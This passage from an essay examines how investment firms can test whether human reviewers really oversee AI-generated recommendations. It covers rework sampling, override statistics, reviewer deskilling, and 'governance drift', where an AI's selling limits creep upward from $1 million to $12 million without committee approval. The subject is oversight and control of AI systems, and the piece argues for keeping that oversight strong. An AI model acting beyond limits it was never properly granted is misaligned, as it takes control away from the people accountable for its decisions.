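| Which sources the reviewer opened | Errors the reviewer had little chance of finding | Whether the reviewer read or understood the source |
| Independent rework of a sample | How often the model is wrong, and which errors passed | Rare errors, unless the sample is large |
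| Results after overrides and after acceptances | Whether overrides help on average, given enough of them | Whether any one decision was sound |

Records of time and sources are better evidence that a review was inadequate than that it was good. A manager who approved the manufacturer sale without opening the filing could not have found the note about the acquisition, but one who opened the filing may not have read it. In Lijo's test, the AI reviewers corrected the error every time they looked up a line that exposed it. People are less reliable. When Becker and colleagues tracked students' eyes, the students had looked directly at nearly half of the targets they missed.

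Reviewers also need to see what the model did, such as which pages of a filing it opened. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that people cannot reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone.

If a manager records a view before reading the model's memo, the firm can see the model's influence directly. If the manager writes "keep 4%" and then approves a cut to 2.5%, the memo changed the decision. That may be sensible, because the memo may contain news the manager had not seen. But if the manager's final figure matches the model's in 98 cases out of 100, whatever they wrote beforehand, the firm should check whether the manager had good reasons for those changes.

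Independent rework is the most informative of these measures and the most expensive. An analyst who has not seen the memo starts from the filing and reaches a separate recommendation. Comparing the analyst's recommendations with the memos' gives an estimate of the share of memo recommendations that are wrong, which is the other unknown in the formula. Ren and colleagues rank such re-performance above a firm's internal logs as evidence about a trading agent. The sample should include holdings the model raised no concern about, or it will miss errors of omission.

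Rework on a small sample gives only a rough error rate. If an analyst finds two errors in 40 memos, the estimate is 5%, but the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 17%. Two competent analysts may also disagree about whether 2.5% is the right size for a holding, so the firm has to decide in advance which differences count as errors.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that AI companies record how severe each defect was and whether they found it during review, after review or once the work was in use. An investment firm could similarly record how severe each error was and whether someone found it before approval, between approval and execution, or after the trade. If people start finding more of the serious errors after the trade, review is probably getting worse, or the model's errors are getting harder to find.

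A firm can compare the investment result of each override with what would have happened if the manager had followed the model. This is fairer than comparing overrides with acceptances, because reviewers tend to override the doubtful cases, so the two groups differ from the start. Even then, it can take years to tell whether the overrides helped or were just lucky. Suppose overrides add 1% per trade on average, and individual results vary around that with a standard deviation of 10%. The firm would need about 400 overrides to distinguish the benefit from chance, which would take more than eight years at four a month.

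### Governance drift

A test shows how review works on the day of the test, and that can change without anyone deciding to change it. The CFA Institute post uses the term "governance drift" for cases where a system's autonomy gradually expands without a matching change in oversight. Firms widen a system's limits to reduce overrides and never tighten them again, or give it new tasks because it "seems to work".

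Suppose the fund's AI may sell up to $1 million of any holding in a day without approval. Managers complain about having to approve so many small sales, so an engineer raises the limit to $3 million. Someone temporarily raises it to $6 million during a busy week, and a year later it is $12 million. The system can now sell the manufacturer's shares without approval, although the investment committee never discussed whether it should.

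Each change may have looked reasonable at the time. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* identifies two pressures behind such changes: people stop checking a system that is usually right, and they remove human approval steps that slow down a fast system. If overrides fall because managers have stopped reading, the firm may also mistake the lower rate for proof that it should give the model more freedom.

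The most useful record for detecting drift is a dated history of every change to a limit or permission, showing the old value, the new value, the reason and who authorised it. Under *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, only a named, accountable person may widen a system's limits. Temporary changes should expire unless that person renews them. A firm can also compare the jobs the system does with the committee's approved list.

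Human review can weaken even when no one changes the approval settings. The share of orders that go out without individual approval can rise from 5% to 40% because the system starts to place smaller orders. If the median review time falls from six minutes to forty seconds while each reviewer's queue doubles, reviewers may have stopped making decisions even though every order still has a named approver. A firm would need records of review times and workloads to detect this.

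Giving AI more autonomy is not wrong in itself. Mills expects people in retail finance to move gradually from operator to approver to observer, and to need new skills as they do. A firm can make that move deliberately, after seeing how often its reviewers catch errors and telling clients what has changed.

### Analysts who never learn the work

Neely's concern about Arca, that the people who approve plans may end up with the least practice at making them, also applies to investment research. An analyst who has adjusted several sets of accounts for acquisitions will look for an explanatory note when unpaid bills suddenly jump. If a model prepares every memo, a junior analyst may first encounter the problem when they are already responsible for catching it.

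Some evidence from medicine suggests that people lose skills when they work with AI. The software vendor Evolution AI cites a finding in the 2026 International AI Safety Report that clinicians' tumour detection rates during colonoscopy fell by about six percentage points after several months of working with AI. Those clinicians already had the skill, but a junior analyst working with AI may never acquire it. The size of the effect in investment research is unknown.

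*Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends that reviewers be able to do the task without AI, practise it on a schedule and take regular unaided tests with seeded errors. An investment firm could ask each junior analyst to analyse one company a month from its filings alone. It could also compare how often analysts who trained before the model was introduced and those who trained after it catch errors at the same stage of their careers.

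Few people would object if analysts forgot how to do long division, because analysts with a calculator still choose which figures to divide. Checking a good model's work may also teach them something. But in the manufacturer memo the arithmetic was correct, and the error was failing to ask where the unpaid bills came from. A seeded-error test will show whether junior analysts can find errors like that without having done the work themselves.

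### Is performance the only test that matters?

These tests take staff time. If each planted error takes two hours to prepare and fifteen minutes to review, 30 of them take about 68 hours. Reworking ten memos a month at three hours each adds 360 hours a year. The total is roughly a quarter of one analyst's working year, which is manageable for an $800 million fund but a heavy load for an adviser with three staff. A small firm could test only its largest decisions or share a library of test memos with other firms.

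A related question is whether AI saves enough time to justify its errors. Lijo suggests dividing the time saved by the number of extra errors that get through. If a tool saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three more errors per 100 tasks, it is worthwhile only if the average error takes less than 600 minutes to deal with.

A reviewer can read every filing, catch most of the planted errors and still make the fund's results worse by overruling good recommendations. The results might reveal this when tests of diligence would not. A sceptical manager might therefore argue, with some force, that investors pay for returns, so the only test that matters is whether the fund makes money.

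Investment results take a long time to become informative. Suppose a fund beats its market index by one percentage point a year on average, with a standard deviation of five points. It would take nearly a century to distinguish that from luck with 95% confidence. Performance is a better test for a systematic fund, which has thousands of trades to measure. For a wealth adviser, returns can be misleading, since a portfolio that is far too risky for a retired client will look excellent while markets rise.

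Good performance also cannot show that a person made the decisions. If a firm finds that its reviewers catch almost nothing and the model does well anyway, it may have a reasonable case for ending the reviews, but it would need a lot of evidence first. Lijo calculates that a firm must check about 300 recommendations in a row without finding an error to be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are wrong. The firm would also have to stop promising clients that a person decides.
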